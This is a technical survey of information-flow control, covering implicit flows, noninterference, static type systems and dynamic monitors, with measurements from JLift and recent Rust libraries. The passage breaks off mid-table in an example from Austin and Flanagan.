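# Static and dynamic enforcement of information-flow control, and the problem of implicit flows

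## How a program leaks a secret by branching on it

Information-flow control deals with where data goes after a program has legitimately read it. Access control determines who may open a file, but it doesn't limit what a program does with the contents afterwards. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) point out in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* that neither access control nor encryption directly addresses a policy such as preventing an attacker who observes a system's outputs from inferring its secret inputs. Under such a policy, a tax program could read a person's income to do its work, but nothing it sent back to its maker could depend on that income.

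A program can break such a policy by copying the secret or by making a decision on it. Russo and Sabelfeld, in *Dynamic vs. Static Flow-Sensitive Security Analysis*, illustrate each with a single line:

```
public := secret
```

```
if secret then public := 1
```

Let `secret` hold 0 or 1, and let `public` start at 0. The assignment `public := secret` makes the two variables equal, so anyone who can read `public` learns the secret. The conditional `if secret = 1 then public := 1` also makes them equal, because `public` becomes 1 when `secret` is 1 and stays 0 otherwise. The conditional only ever writes the constant 1, which is already visible in the program text, so the secret leaks through whether the write happens.

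Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), gave the two kinds of leak their names. An explicit flow passes information by copying or computing with a value. An implicit flow passes it through the choice of which code runs. Her observation about implicit flows, which causes most of the trouble in this subject, is that they occur whether or not the conditional code executes. Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, have a neat example, where `x` is 0 or 1:

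```
y := 1; if x = 0 then y := 0
```

At the end, `y` equals `x` in both cases. If `x` is 1, the program sets `y` to 1 and then skips an assignment, and skipping it still reveals `x`.

A program can leak an entire secret one bit at a time by using a conditional for each bit. *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis* gives a test on `secret % 2` that copies the last bit of a secret number into a public variable; 32 such tests, one for each bit, copy an entire 32-bit number. The paper also describes a variant that uses an array `a` initially filled with zeros. The program sets `a[secret] = 1`, then searches the array in a loop and copies the position of the 1 into a public variable, which recovers the entire secret even though the loop never mentions `secret`.

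### Labels and the program-counter label

To stop such flows, a mechanism needs a record of which data is sensitive. A label marks how secret a value or variable is. The simplest policy has two labels, low (L) for public and high (H) for secret, with the ordering L ⊑ H, which means that information may flow from low to high but not from high to low. When a program computes a value from several others, the result's label is the join (⊔) of their labels, which is the least label at least as restrictive as each of them. With two labels, L ⊔ L = L, and every other combination gives H.

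Denning's model allows many more labels, provided that they form a lattice (a partial order in which any two labels have a join and a greatest lower bound). She argues that this structure follows from the meaning of flow, given a finite set of labels with no redundant ones. For example, the ordering has to be transitive because running `b := a` and then `c := b` has the effect of `c := a`, so a policy that allowed the first two assignments but forbade the third would be inconsistent. Similarly, anyone allowed to run `c := a + b` can set `b` to 0 and obtain `c := a`, so the join has to be at least as restrictive as the labels of `a` and `b`. The four military levels from unclassified to top secret form such a lattice, and so do sets of categories. With medical, financial and criminal records, a label is a subset of {med, fin, crim}, the ordering is inclusion and the join is union, so a value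 computed from a diagnosis and a bank balance has the label {med, fin}.

Labels on data handle explicit flows. The assignment `public := secret` puts a high value into a low variable, which can be detected by comparing their labels. `public := 1` passes the same check because the constant is low, but it can leak a secret when it is inside a conditional on that secret. The mechanism therefore also has to label the assignment's position in the program. This label, called the program-counter label or pc, is the join of the labels of all the conditions that determined that the current instruction runs.

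The idea is Fenton's, from a Cambridge thesis of 1973 and an article of 1974. He described an abstract computer, the Data Mark Machine, that attaches labels to its storage and one further label to its program counter. As Denning describes it, the machine keeps the pc on a stack. On entering a conditional, it saves the current pc and replaces it with the join of the pc and the condition's label. On leaving the conditional, it restores the saved pc. Here is a small clinic program with two nested conditionals, in which `paid` is low and `ill` is high:

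```
1  if paid then
2      visits := visits + 1
3      if ill then
4          flag := 1
5      letters := letters + 1
6  day := day + 1
```

| Line | What happens to the pc | pc, with `paid` low and `ill` high | pc, with `paid` {fin} and `ill` {med} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | L | ∅ |
| 2 | entered `if paid` | L ⊔ L = L | ∅ ∪ {fin} = {fin} |
| 4 | entered `if ill` | L ⊔ H = H | {fin} ∪ {med} = {fin, med} |
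| 5 | left `if ill` | L | {fin} |
| 6 | left `if paid` | L | ∅ |

The last column repeats the calculation with sets of categories, and the pc at line 4 records that reaching that line depended on both a financial and a medical fact.

Before each assignment `x := e` the machine checks that

$$\text{label}(e) \sqcup pc \sqsubseteq \text{label}(x)$$

and it refuses to execute the assignment if the check fails. At line 4 the constant 1 is low but the pc is high, so the join is H and `flag` has to be a high variable. Line 5 is harmless even though it comes after the test on `ill`, because `letters` goes up for ill and healthy patients alike; this is why the machine restores the old pc on the way out. (In a language with unrestricted jumps it takes an analysis of the control flow to find where "the way out" is.) Chong, in *Language-Based Security*, a set of lecture slides, reads the pc from two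 sides. It is an upper bound on the information that affects whether a command runs, and therefore also a lower bound on the labels of everything the command may write.

Most early mechanisms, like Fenton's, worked while the program ran. Denning and Denning moved the check into the compiler, which certifies a program only if its text specifies no forbidden flow, explicit or implicit. They prove that their compiler certifies a program only if it is secure, so Zdancewic is slightly harsh when he remarks, in his slides on this history, that the program analyses of the 1970s came with no proofs of correctness. But by "secure" the Dennings again mean that the program text specifies no forbidden flow. Their theorem does not connect the check to anything an observer could learn, which would first require a definition of what it means for the observer to learn nothing.

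### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, supplied one. They wanted to separate the policy, meaning what a system must guarantee, from any account of how the system works. Their system is a state machine with several users, each of whom issues commands and sees outputs. Take any sequence of commands *w*, and let *p*(*w*) be the same sequence after deleting every command that came from a group of users *G*. The group *G* does not interfere with another group *G′* if, for every *w* and every user *u* in *G′*,

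$$\text{output to } u \text{ after } w \;=\; \text{output to } u \text{ after } p(w).$$

Whatever the first group does, the second group sees what it would have seen if the first group had done nothing. One example applies the same requirement to the commands that create, write, modify or delete a file. If these commands do not interfere with user *u*, and the file did not exist at the start, then the system must keep reporting to *u* that the file does not exist, even after someone has created it.

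For programs with variables, a later formulation is more convenient; *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis* credits it to Volpano, Smith and Irvine. Write $m_1 =_L m_2$ when two memories agree on every low variable, whatever their high variables hold. A program *c* is noninterfering if, for all memories $m_1$ and $m_2$,

$$m_1 =_L m_2,\quad \langle c, m_1\rangle \Downarrow m_1',\quad \langle c, m_2\rangle \Downarrow m_2' \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; m_1' =_L m_2'$$

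where $\langle c, m\rangle \Downarrow m'$ means that *c*, started in memory *m*, finishes in memory *m′*. In words, two starts that differ only in their secrets must end with the same public values. With more than two labels, the condition has to hold for an observer at each label. (The formula says nothing about runs that never finish, and this turns out to matter for how much can leak.)

Under this definition, `if secret then public := 1` interferes. Two runs that start with `public` = 0, one with `secret` = 0 and the other with `secret` = 1, agree on low variables at the start but not at the end. `public := secret` fails on the same pair of memories, so one definition covers both explicit and implicit flows. It does not refer to either kind of flow, to labels on intermediate values, or to a pc. The program `if secret then public := 1 else public := 1` is noninterfering because `public`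 always ends up as 1, but the Data Mark Machine would refuse both assignments. The pc check is a way to guarantee noninterference, but it also refuses some harmless programs.

All of this concerns confidentiality. Integrity reverses the ordering. Trusted data may flow anywhere, but untrusted data must not influence trusted data, either by being copied into it or by determining which trusted action runs.

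### Why a single run cannot settle the matter

Many security rules apply to one run of a program at a time. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example "Do not write to the network after reading a file." The record of a single run is enough to show that the run breaks this rule, and a program obeys the rule if each of its runs does. Clarkson and Schneider call such a rule a trace property. Formally, it is a set *P* of acceptable runs (traces), and a program whose possible runs form the set *T* satisfies it when $T \subseteq P$.

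Noninterference does not have this form, as the one-line conditional shows. We can record a run as the sequence of memories it passes through. When `secret` is 0, the run of `if secret then public := 1` looks exactly like a run of a program that does nothing. When `secret` is 1, it looks exactly like a run of `public := 1`. Both of those programs are noninterfering. Any set *P* broad enough to accept them therefore contains every run of the leaking program, and accepts that program too. The leak is a difference between the two runs and does not appear in either run alone.

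Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement of this sort a hyperproperty, which is a set of sets of runs. The program satisfies it when *T* is one of those sets. They express observational determinism, a close relative of noninterference, as the condition that any two runs in *T* whose first states look the same to a low observer must also look the same to that observer in full.

Removing some of a system's possible runs can break a hyperproperty, but it can never break a trace property, because a subset of acceptable runs is still acceptable. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit *h*, choosing among these at random. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever *h* is, so the system meets the policy that the set of possible outputs must not depend on the secret. If runs are removed so that the system always outputs *h*, it reveals the secret, even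 though every remaining run was possible before.

The choice between static and dynamic enforcement stems from this. In Chong's definition, a static mechanism enforces security before execution and a dynamic one enforces it during execution; hybrid mechanisms combine the two. A dynamic mechanism usually observes only one run, with its actual values, but noninterference relates that run to others that never took place. A static mechanism can analyze the program text, which describes every run, but it must decide whether the program is secure without knowing the values.

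Neither position allows an exact answer. Denning and Denning show that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether some execution causes a forbidden flow. Consider the statement `if f(x) halts then y := 0`, where `f` is an arbitrary computation. It causes a flow into `y` only if `f(x)` halts, so a procedure that always gave the right verdict would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. They also cite a result of Jones and Lipton that no mechanism can reject exactly the insecure executions of a program. A mechanism can instead enforce a stricter condition that it is able to check. Russo and Sabelfeld give the usual condition for a dynamic mechanism, which applies to a single run and forbids assignment to a low variable while the pc is high.

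In her 1976 paper, Denning also uses "static" and "dynamic" for a separate distinction. With static binding, a variable keeps one label throughout, and with dynamic binding, the label changes with the variable's contents. Later authors call mechanisms with dynamic binding flow-sensitive, and these can check a program before or during its run.

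## Checking the program before it runs

The Dennings' proof did not establish what an observer could still learn from a certified program. Volpano, Smith and Irvine (1996) settled this in *A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis* by restating the check as a type system. Compilers already use type systems to reject errors such as dividing a number by a string. Here the types are security labels, and Volpano, Smith and Irvine proved that every program the rules accept is noninterfering.

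### Rules for fixed labels

Each variable *x* has a fixed label, $\gamma(x)$. The type of an expression is a label τ. A command has a type of the form τ *cmd*, which means that the command assigns only to variables labeled τ or higher. The label τ is therefore a lower bound on the command's writes, which is how Chong describes the pc. The command can safely run wherever the pc is τ or lower.

In the rules below, the conditions stand above the line and the conclusion below it, and $\gamma \vdash e : \tau$ means that *e* has type τ given the labels in γ. (Volpano and colleagues begin with a separate rule for raising and lowering types, then prove that building it into the other rules, as here, accepts the same programs.) For expressions:

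$$\frac{\gamma(x) \sqsubseteq \tau}{\gamma \vdash x : \tau} \qquad\qquad \frac{\gamma \vdash e : \tau \quad \gamma \vdash e' : \tau}{\gamma \vdash e + e' : \tau}$$

A variable's type can be its own label or any higher one. A constant has every type, and a sum has type τ if both of its parts do. So `public + secret` has type H, since both variables can have type H, but it doesn't have type L, since `secret` can't.

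For an assignment:

$$\frac{\gamma \vdash e : \gamma(x) \quad \tau \sqsubseteq \gamma(x)}{\gamma \vdash x := e \,:\, \tau\ \textit{cmd}}$$

The expression assigned to *x* must have the label of *x* as a type, which rules out explicit flows. The assignment then has type τ *cmd* for any τ at or below the label of *x*. So `secret := 1` has types H *cmd* and L *cmd*, while `public := 1` has only type L *cmd*.

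For a conditional:

$$\frac{\gamma \vdash e : \tau \quad \gamma \vdash c : \tau\ \textit{cmd} \quad \gamma \vdash c' : \tau\ \textit{cmd} \quad \tau' \sqsubseteq \tau}{\gamma \vdash \text{if } e \text{ then } c \text{ else } c' \,:\, \tau'\ \textit{cmd}}$$

A single label τ must be at least as high as the test's label and no higher than the label of any variable either branch writes. If the test is high, τ must be H, so both branches may write only high variables. The last condition allows the whole conditional to take a lower type, so it can appear in sequence with commands that write low variables.

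A loop has the same rule with one body instead of two branches:

$$\frac{\gamma \vdash e : \tau \quad \gamma \vdash c : \tau\ \textit{cmd} \quad \tau' \sqsubseteq \tau}{\gamma \vdash \text{while } e \text{ do } c \,:\, \tau'\ \textit{cmd}}$$

A loop's body may write only to variables at least as secret as the loop's condition. A sequence `c; c'` has type τ *cmd* if both of its commands have that type.

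Here is the clinic program again, with `ill` and `flag` high and every other variable low. The checker works outwards from the innermost command.

| Command | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `flag := 1` | H *cmd* | `flag` is high, and the constant 1 has every type |
| `if ill then flag := 1` | H *cmd*, lowered to L *cmd* | the test has type H and the branch has type H *cmd* |
| `letters := letters + 1` | L *cmd* | `letters` is low on both sides |
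| `visits := visits + 1` | L *cmd* | `visits` is low on both sides |
| `if paid then` (the three commands above, in sequence) | L *cmd* | the test has type L and the body has type L *cmd* |
| `day := day + 1` | L *cmd* | `day` is low on both sides |

A missing `else` branch writes nothing, so it can be given any type. Every line therefore has a type, and the checker accepts the program. The checker doesn't need a stack to restore the pc after `if ill`, because the rule for conditionals constrains only the code inside the branches.

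Now declare `flag` low and check the same lines:

| Command | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `flag := 1` | L *cmd* only | `flag` is low, so H *cmd* would require H ⊑ L |
| `if ill then flag := 1` | none | the test has only type H, and the branch has only type L *cmd* |

No τ satisfies the rule for the conditional, so the checker rejects the whole program. It does this without examining any patient record, and the rejection applies even to healthy patients, for whom `flag := 1` would never run.

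A programmer does not have to write every label. A compiler can give each unlabelled variable an unknown label, collect the inequalities that the rules impose on the unknowns, and solve them.

### Why accepted programs are noninterfering

The proof rests on two lemmas, which restate what the types mean:

- **Simple Security.** If an expression has type τ, every variable in it has the label τ or a lower one. An expression of type L therefore reads nothing high.
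- **Confinement.** If a command has type τ *cmd*, every variable it assigns to has the label τ or a higher one. A command that may run under a high pc therefore writes nothing low.

When two runs of the same accepted program start from memories that agree on all low variables, an assignment to a low variable preserves that agreement. The assigned expression has type L, so by Simple Security it reads only low variables, and both runs store the same value. An assignment to a high variable leaves the low variables unchanged. At a conditional or loop with a low test, the test has the same value in both runs, so they take the same path, and the same argument applies to the commands inside.

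If the test is high, the two runs can take different branches of a conditional or repeat a loop a different number of times. But the rules require the branches or loop body to have type H *cmd*. By Confinement, neither run changes a low variable inside the conditional or loop, so the two memories still agree on low variables once both runs have left it. Induction over the execution extends this proof to whole programs.

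The argument covers only pairs of runs that both finish. The loop `while secret do secret := 1` passes the check, yet it halts when `secret` is 0 and hangs when `secret` is 1. The theorem therefore establishes termination-insensitive noninterference, which does not cover what an observer learns from whether a program halts.

Earlier researchers had offered soundness proofs of another kind. They attached labels to values at run time according to Denning's rules, then showed that the static check agreed with those labels. Volpano and colleagues object that this begs the question, since nobody had shown that the run-time labels were right. Their own theorem is about ordinary execution without labels, and it justifies accepting some programs that look insecure. In the program below, `x` is high, and `y` is a low variable that exists only inside its branch:

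```
if x = 1 then (local y := 1 in c) else (local y := 0 in c')
```

The value of `x` flows into the low variable `y`. The rules still accept this if `c` and `c'` have type H *cmd*, because then neither can copy `y` into a low variable that outlives the branch.

Additions to the language can also invalidate the theorem. With a random-number generator, a program can run `z := rand()` where `z` is low. Two runs from identical memories can then end differently, so the theorem fails even though no secret has leaked. Deliberate exceptions to the policy are more troublesome. Volpano and colleagues discuss a `trust` operator, which converts untrusted data to trusted data (a form of endorsement). The theorem no longer holds once this operator is added, and they find it difficult to say what the check then guarantees.

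### Labels that change with the contents

Fixed labels cause needless rejections. Russo and Sabelfeld give this program, where `secret` starts high:

```
secret := 0; if secret then public := 1
```

By the time of the test, `secret` holds the constant 0, so the program reveals nothing about the original value of `secret`. Because labels are fixed, the test still has type H and `public := 1` still has type L *cmd*, so the checker rejects the program. The order of the commands doesn't affect the result, and the checker accepts a program only if it would accept each part on its own.

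Hunt and Sands (2006), in *On Flow-Sensitive Security Types*, let the label of a variable change from one line to the next. Their judgement $pc \vdash \Gamma\,\{c\}\,\Gamma'$ says that if the variables have the labels in Γ before *c*, and *c* runs under the label *pc*, then they have the labels in Γ′ afterwards. The type *t* of an expression is simply the join of the current labels of its variables, written $\Gamma \vdash e : t$. For an assignment:

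$$\frac{\Gamma \vdash e : t}{pc \vdash \Gamma\,\{x := e\}\,\Gamma[x \mapsto pc \sqcup t]}$$

The variable *x* takes the join of the pc and the label of the expression, and all other labels stay as they were. The checker never rejects an assignment. Instead, it compares the labels at the end with the policy, which might require `public` to finish low. (Russo and Sabelfeld's version of the system has output commands, and there the checker also requires the pc and the label of the output value to be no higher than the label of the channel.)

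For a conditional:

$$\frac{\Gamma \vdash e : t \quad pc \sqcup t \vdash \Gamma\,\{c_1\}\,\Gamma_1 \quad pc \sqcup t \vdash \Gamma\,\{c_2\}\,\Gamma_2}{pc \vdash \Gamma\,\{\text{if } e \text{ then } c_1 \text{ else } c_2\}\,\Gamma_1 \sqcup \Gamma_2}$$

The checker analyses each branch from the same starting labels, under a pc that includes the label of the test. It then joins the two results variable by variable. These rules give the following labels for Russo and Sabelfeld's program, and for the same program without its first assignment:

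| Point in the program | With `secret := 0` first | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| At the test | `secret` L, `public` L | `secret` H, `public` L |
| pc inside the conditional | L | H |
| After `public := 1` | `public` L | `public` H |
| After the missing `else` branch | `public` L | `public` L |
| After the join | `public` L: accepted | `public` H: rejected |

In the last column, `public` ends up high whichever branch a run takes. The checker analyzes both branches, so it can record that `public` carries information about `secret` even when the run doesn't assign to it. A monitor follows only the branch that runs, and Russo and Sabelfeld later proved that no sound monitor can accept every program these rules accept without some static analysis.

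A loop needs repeated analysis, because a secret may take several iterations to reach its destination. Consider this body, with `temp` and `public` low at the start:

```
while n > 0 do (public := temp; temp := secret; n := n - 1)
```

The first pass over the loop body leaves `public` low and makes `temp` high. The checker joins these labels with those from before the loop and analyses the body again, which makes `public` high. Another pass changes nothing, so the checker stops. It always stops eventually, because the set of labels is finite and each join can only keep a label or raise it.

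Hunt and Sands prove their system sound in the termination-insensitive sense. The final value of a variable can depend only on variables whose initial labels were no higher than its final label. The system still rejects some harmless programs. Their example is `if h = 0 then l := h else l := 0`, which always sets `l` to 0. Both assignments happen under a high pc, so `l` ends with a high label.

Hunt and Sands prove that a single analysis with moving labels determines the system's verdict for every choice of labels and every policy. In this analysis, labels are sets of variables, and each variable starts with the set containing only itself. At the end, the label of `public` lists every variable whose initial value might have affected it. That label is {`public`} for Russo and Sabelfeld's program, and {`public`, `secret`} without the first assignment. If the system rejects a program under the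 labels the policy uses, a richer set of labels therefore never makes the system accept it.

Hunt and Sands also show how to translate any program that passes the flow-sensitive rules into an equivalent one that passes with fixed labels. The translation splits each variable into one copy for each label and moves the contents between copies when the label changes. Russo and Sabelfeld's program becomes `secret_L := 0; if secret_L then public_L := 1`, and the original secret stays in `secret_H`, which the program no longer reads. The new program can be quadratically larger than the old one, though Hunt and Sands expect such growth to be rare. So the flow-sensitive rules spare programmers some rewriting, but any computation they allow can also be written with fixed labels.

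### What a static check requires

A static checker analyzes every branch of a program, including branches that no test has run. A program that passes needs no labels or checks while it runs, so the checker never stops it halfway through a payment or a file update. Because the verdict depends on the program's text, not on the secret, a rejection reveals nothing about the secret's value.

The checker needs the code in advance. Russo and Sabelfeld point out that this is awkward for web applications, which may assemble code while they run. Similarly, an AI agent has to write its plan before carrying it out if the plan is to be checked this way. Someone also has to specify which data is secret and which outputs are public, and the checker has to account for every way a program in the language can change the order of execution. In a language such as Java, these include exceptions, which are errors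 that interrupt the normal order.

King, Hicks and colleagues (2008), in *Implicit Flows*, measured how many of a static checker's alarms were real. They used JLift, a tool that extends the checker of Jif (a version of Java with security labels in its types) to follow flows between procedures in ordinary Java code. They tested three authentication methods from J2SSH, a library for secure remote login, and three cryptographic routines from the Bouncy Castle library. They labelled sensitive data, such as passwords and keys, as secret and the outputs as public, then inspected every alarm by hand. They counted an alarm as real only if they could confirm that the program could follow the reported path.

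| Code under test | Alarms | Real | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| J2SSH, password | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| J2SSH, keyboard-interactive | 23 | 4 | 19 |
| J2SSH, public key | 170 | 59 | 111 |
| Bouncy Castle, RSA encryption | 218 | 32 | 186 |
| Bouncy Castle, MD5 hashing | 209 | 10 | 199 |
| Bouncy Castle, DES encryption | 260 | 53 | 207 |
| All | 887 | 162 | 725 |

Only 17 alarms were for explicit flows, and all 17 were real. The other 870 were for implicit flows, of which 145 were real and 725 false. A tool that ignored implicit flows would have raised no false alarms on this code, but it would have missed about nine tenths of the real flows.

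Unchecked exceptions, which a Java program can raise without declaring them, caused 757 alarms, 706 of them false. For example, the Java call `obj.equals(other)` fails if `obj` is null (refers to no object). If the call runs under a high pc and nothing catches the failure, the crash is visible to the public and reveals something about the secret. The checker must raise an alarm unless it can prove that `obj` is never null, and Jif's analysis could do this only for local variables. Possible null references produced 475 of the alarms, 455 of them false, and array accesses produced another 233, 204 of them false. The checker flagged nearly every line of the DES code that prepares the key. To rule out those alarms, it would have needed the contents of several constant arrays and the range of each index.

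Warnings about ordinary conditionals were much more accurate, with 14 false alarms out of 46. King and colleagues trace only three false alarms to fixed labels, the defect that Hunt and Sands repaired. In those cases, a variable held secret data at one time and public data at another. On this code, a better analysis of exceptions would have helped far more than a more flexible treatment of labels.

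King and colleagues did not grade the severity of the 162 real flows, so the count is a weak measure of danger. In the DES code, for example, the size of the public output depends on the size of the secret input, which technically violates noninterference. Some of the login code revealed that a username was valid, but only after the user had given the right password. The sample is also small, at six routines from two libraries, and cryptographic code contains unusually many operations on secrets.

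Programmers who used Jif directly had worked around the problem by catching exceptions and ignoring them. In Civitas, a remote voting system with over 13,000 lines of Jif, King and colleagues found 568 places where the code catches a run-time exception and ignores it. In 429 of them, the programmers had named the exception `imposs`. The checker accepts this code without verifying the programmer's claim that the exception is impossible. King and colleagues recommend better analysis of exceptions, and suggest that tools report explicit flows first, then implicit flows from ordinary conditionals, and finally flows from exceptions.

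### Static checking in Rust

Jif has its own compiler, so using it means giving up Java's standard tools. Recent work on Rust, a widely used systems language, puts the check in a library without changing the compiler. *Cocoon* (Lamba, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) requires a program to handle secret values inside marked regions called secret blocks. Code in a secret block may write only to variables at least as secret as the block, and may call only functions that have no side effects. Cocoon's generated code for a block also catches run-time failures and substitutes a default value, so a failure in the block does not cause a publicly visible crash, which was a problem in JLift.

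*Filament* (Ching, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) follows the rules above more closely by attaching a label to each variable and tracking the pc. An integer with the label A has the type `Labeled<i32, A>`, and the label exists only during compilation. Rust's `if` accepts only a plain true-or-false value, so a branch on a labelled value doesn't compile unless the programmer puts it in a `pc_block!` and states the starting pc. Filament then joins the label of each condition to the pc and replaces each assignment with a version that compiles only if the pc may flow to the variable's label. A branch on public data doesn't need a `pc_block!`, because its pc is already the lowest label.

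One of the test programs counts the days on which Alice and Bob are both free. Their calendars are labeled A and B, and the branch that increases the count depends on both, so it runs under the join of the two labels, AB. The program compiles if the count is labeled AB but not if it is labeled A. To print the total, the program must explicitly declassify it.

Ching and colleagues rewrote four programs from the Cocoon project and added JPMail, an email client first written in Jif. The table gives some of their measurements.

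| Program | Original lines | Lines with Filament | Lines with label annotations | Change in compile time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 29 | 36 | 14 | +2.66% |
| Battleship (a game) | 286 | 293 | 16 | +9.81% |
| Spotify TUI (a music client) | 10,912 | 10,966 | 36 | +0.45% |
| Servo (a browser engine) | 327,096 | 327,160 | 61 | −2.32% |
| JPMail | 1,894 | 2,006 | 199 | not reported |

Ching and colleagues attribute Servo's faster compilation to chance variation. Across the four shared programs, Filament needed two pc blocks and 11 declassifications, while Cocoon needed 36 secret blocks and 21 declassifications.

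Servo needed few annotations because its Filament policy covers only which web responses a script may read. Most of its third of a million lines never touch labelled data, so Filament has not checked them all for leaks. JPMail, which handles secrets throughout, is less than a hundredth of Servo's size but needed more than three times as many annotated lines. Filament also trusts outside libraries. It labels a library function's result with the join of its arguments' labels and does not analyse the function's code, whereas JLift raised its hundreds of alarms inside such libraries.

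Neither Rust project has a soundness proof. Lamba and colleagues aim for termination-insensitive noninterference but say that proving it for a language of this size would be a research contribution in itself. Filament's labels are fixed when the program compiles, so it cannot express a policy under which a document becomes public once an embargo ends. *Sound Enforcement of Dynamic Release Information Flow Policy* (2026) extends Filament with labels that can change while the program runs. The compiler checks each label change assuming that the releasing event has occurred, and the running program makes the change only if a flag confirms that it has.

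## Tracking labels at run time and the branch that does not run

A monitor checks each instruction just before it takes effect, so it doesn't need the whole program in advance. It can check code that a web page downloads, or builds from what a user types, while the page is running. But because it checks only instructions that run, it can miss a secret revealed by an assignment the program skips.

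This seemed a good reason to leave enforcement to compilers. In a 2019 lecture, *A Taste of Dynamic Information-Flow Control*, Azevedo de Amorim remarks that people thought sound dynamic enforcement was impossible until Sabelfeld and Russo proved noninterference for a monitored language in *From Dynamic to Static and Back* (2009). But Denning had reported in 1976 that Fenton had proved something close to this, namely that if labels are fixed, his machine can ignore an implicit flow whenever no assignment takes place. Fenton could not relate his result to noninterference because nobody had defined it yet.

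### A monitor with fixed labels

Sabelfeld and Russo's monitor is close to Fenton's machine. It knows the fixed label γ(*x*) of every variable *x*, and it keeps a stack of labels that starts empty. The pc is the join of everything on the stack, or L if the stack is empty. The label of an expression depends on the labels of its variables and not on their values, so `secret * 0` is high. The monitor reacts to four kinds of event:

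| The program is about to | Condition for continuing | Change to the stack |
|---|---|---|
| do nothing (`skip`) | none | none |
| assign *e* to *x* | label(*e*) ⊔ pc ⊑ γ(*x*) | none |
| branch on *e*, in a conditional or loop | none | push label(*e*) |
| leave the conditional or loop body | none | pop the top label |

If an assignment fails its condition, the monitor stops the run. In Sabelfeld and Russo's small language, the monitor pops its label stack at the end of a conditional. They point out that a language with `break` and `continue`, which end a loop or one pass through it early, might need a separate static analysis to find where to pop.

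### Why stopping the run is enough

In the earlier example, `if secret then public := 1`, suppose `public` starts at 0. If `secret` is 1, the test pushes H and the monitor stops the run before the assignment. If `secret` is 0, the run skips the assignment and finishes normally. Although the monitor allows this run of an insecure program, every run that finishes now ends with `public` at 0, so the final value of `public` no longer depends on the secret.

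An observer who notices that a run has stopped still learns that `secret` is 1. Termination-insensitive noninterference permits this leak, just as it permits the loop `while secret do secret := 1`, which the type system accepts. Sabelfeld and Russo say that the monitor collapses the implicit-flow channel into the termination channel. They prove that monitored runs of any program, even an insecure one, have the same guarantee that Volpano and colleagues proved for ordinary runs of typed programs.

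The proof proceeds in the same way until it reaches a high test, where the two runs may take different branches. Each run then has H on its stack until it leaves the conditional, so the monitor stops it if it tries to assign to a low variable. The theorem does not cover stopped runs, so two runs that both finish have not assigned to any low variable inside the conditional. The monitor can therefore ignore the skipped branch, because any run that reaches a low assignment in that branch is stopped and the theorem does not cover it.

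How much protection this gives depends on the secret. The program in section one copies a 32-bit number by testing each bit in turn. Suppose each test has the form `if bit then public := 1`, with a separate public variable for each bit. Under the monitor, the run stops at the first bit that is 1, so someone who sees only the final result, or the lack of one, learns only whether the number is zero. For a random key, that is almost no information. But in the clinic program with `flag` low, which the type checker rejected, the monitor lets the run finish for a healthy patient and stops it at `flag := 1` for a paying patient who is ill, so the stop reveals the diagnosis.

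The type checker and the monitor satisfy the same theorem but differ in what they can leak through termination. In this small language, a typed program with no loops always finishes, so it leaks nothing through termination. The monitor can introduce a termination leak into a loop-free program, but only when it prevents an assignment that the type checker would have rejected. Sabelfeld and Russo suggest reading their result as evidence that neither the static analysis nor termination-insensitive noninterference gives a strong guarantee.

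Ending the run at the first violation also limits how much a program can leak. Fenton's machine only refuses the offending assignment and lets the program continue. Denning saw that a program holding a secret number *x* could then deliberately commit exactly *x* violations, and the program's owner could read *x* from the record of aborted operations. A monitor that ends the run adds at most one entry to that record per run.

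Programs that print while they run need a stricter definition, because the one above allows a program to print a secret and then hang. Sabelfeld and Russo compare the public outputs of two monitored runs that start with the same values in their low variables. The two outputs must be identical, or one must be only the first part of the other.

### What the monitor accepts

Sabelfeld and Russo also prove that the monitor never interferes with a program that passes the type system. Both mechanisms apply the same condition to an assignment, and the monitor's pc is never higher than the one the type checker used at that point. The monitor also accepts programs that the type checker rejects. The slides of a 2009 course, also called *From dynamic to static and back*, give this example, where `h` is high and `l` is low:

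```
l := l * l; if l < 0 then l := h
```

Barring overflow, the square of an integer is never negative, so the program never reaches `l := h`. The type checker doesn't work out what values `l` can have, so it rejects the program for containing an assignment from high to low. The monitor checks only the steps that run, which are an assignment of a low value to a low variable, a test on a low variable, and the end of the conditional. None of these is a violation, so the monitor doesn't stop any run.

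Denning and Denning acknowledged in 1977 that static checking can reject secure programs. Their example was `if x = 0 then if x ≠ 0 then y := z`, under a policy that forbids only the flow from `z` to `y`. No run can satisfy both tests, so `y := z` never runs and the program is secure, but their compiler would not certify it.

Few programmers write branches that can never run, but the same advantage applies to branches that seldom run. Suppose a program contains `if debug then public := secret`, where `debug` is a low variable that is normally false. The type checker rejects the whole program, while the monitor stops it only if someone turns debugging on.

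The monitor still stops some harmless runs. Like Fenton's machine, it rejects the assignment in both branches of `if secret then public := 1 else public := 1`. Because its labels are fixed, it also stops every run of `secret := 1; if secret then public := 1`, even though `secret` is always 1 when tested.

### Letting labels change during the run

Hunt and Sands solved the same problem in static checking by letting each assignment set a new label. This is even more desirable at run time, because JavaScript programmers don't declare a label, or even an ordinary type, for each variable, and low-level code often uses the same register for secret data and then for public data.

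The obvious change is to replace the monitor's condition on `x := e` with an update:

$$\text{label}(x) \;:=\; \text{label}(e) \sqcup pc$$

The monitor then never stops an assignment. Denning writes that the original machine checks that the flow relation holds, while the modified one makes it hold by changing the label. The monitor needs to compare labels with the policy only where data leaves the program, such as when a function returns its result.

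Austin and Flanagan, in *Permissive Dynamic Information Flow Analysis* (2010), call this approach naive, and they show why with a short function whose argument `x` is secret:

```
y := true; z := true;
if x then y := false;
if y then z := false;
return z
```

The first conditional gives `y` the opposite value to `x`, and the second gives `z` the opposite value to `y`. The function therefore returns a copy of `x`. Here is what the monitor records for each value of `x`, with labels in brackets:

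| Step | `x` = true (H) | `x` = false (H) |
|---|---|---|
| `y := true; z := true` | `y` = true (L), `z` = true (L) | `y` = true (L), `z` = true (L) |
| `if x then y := false` | branch runs with pc H: `y` = false (H) | branch skipped: `y` = true (L) |
| `if y then z := false` | branch skipped: `z` = true (L) | branch runs with pc L: `z` = false (L) |
| `return z` | true (L) | false (L) |
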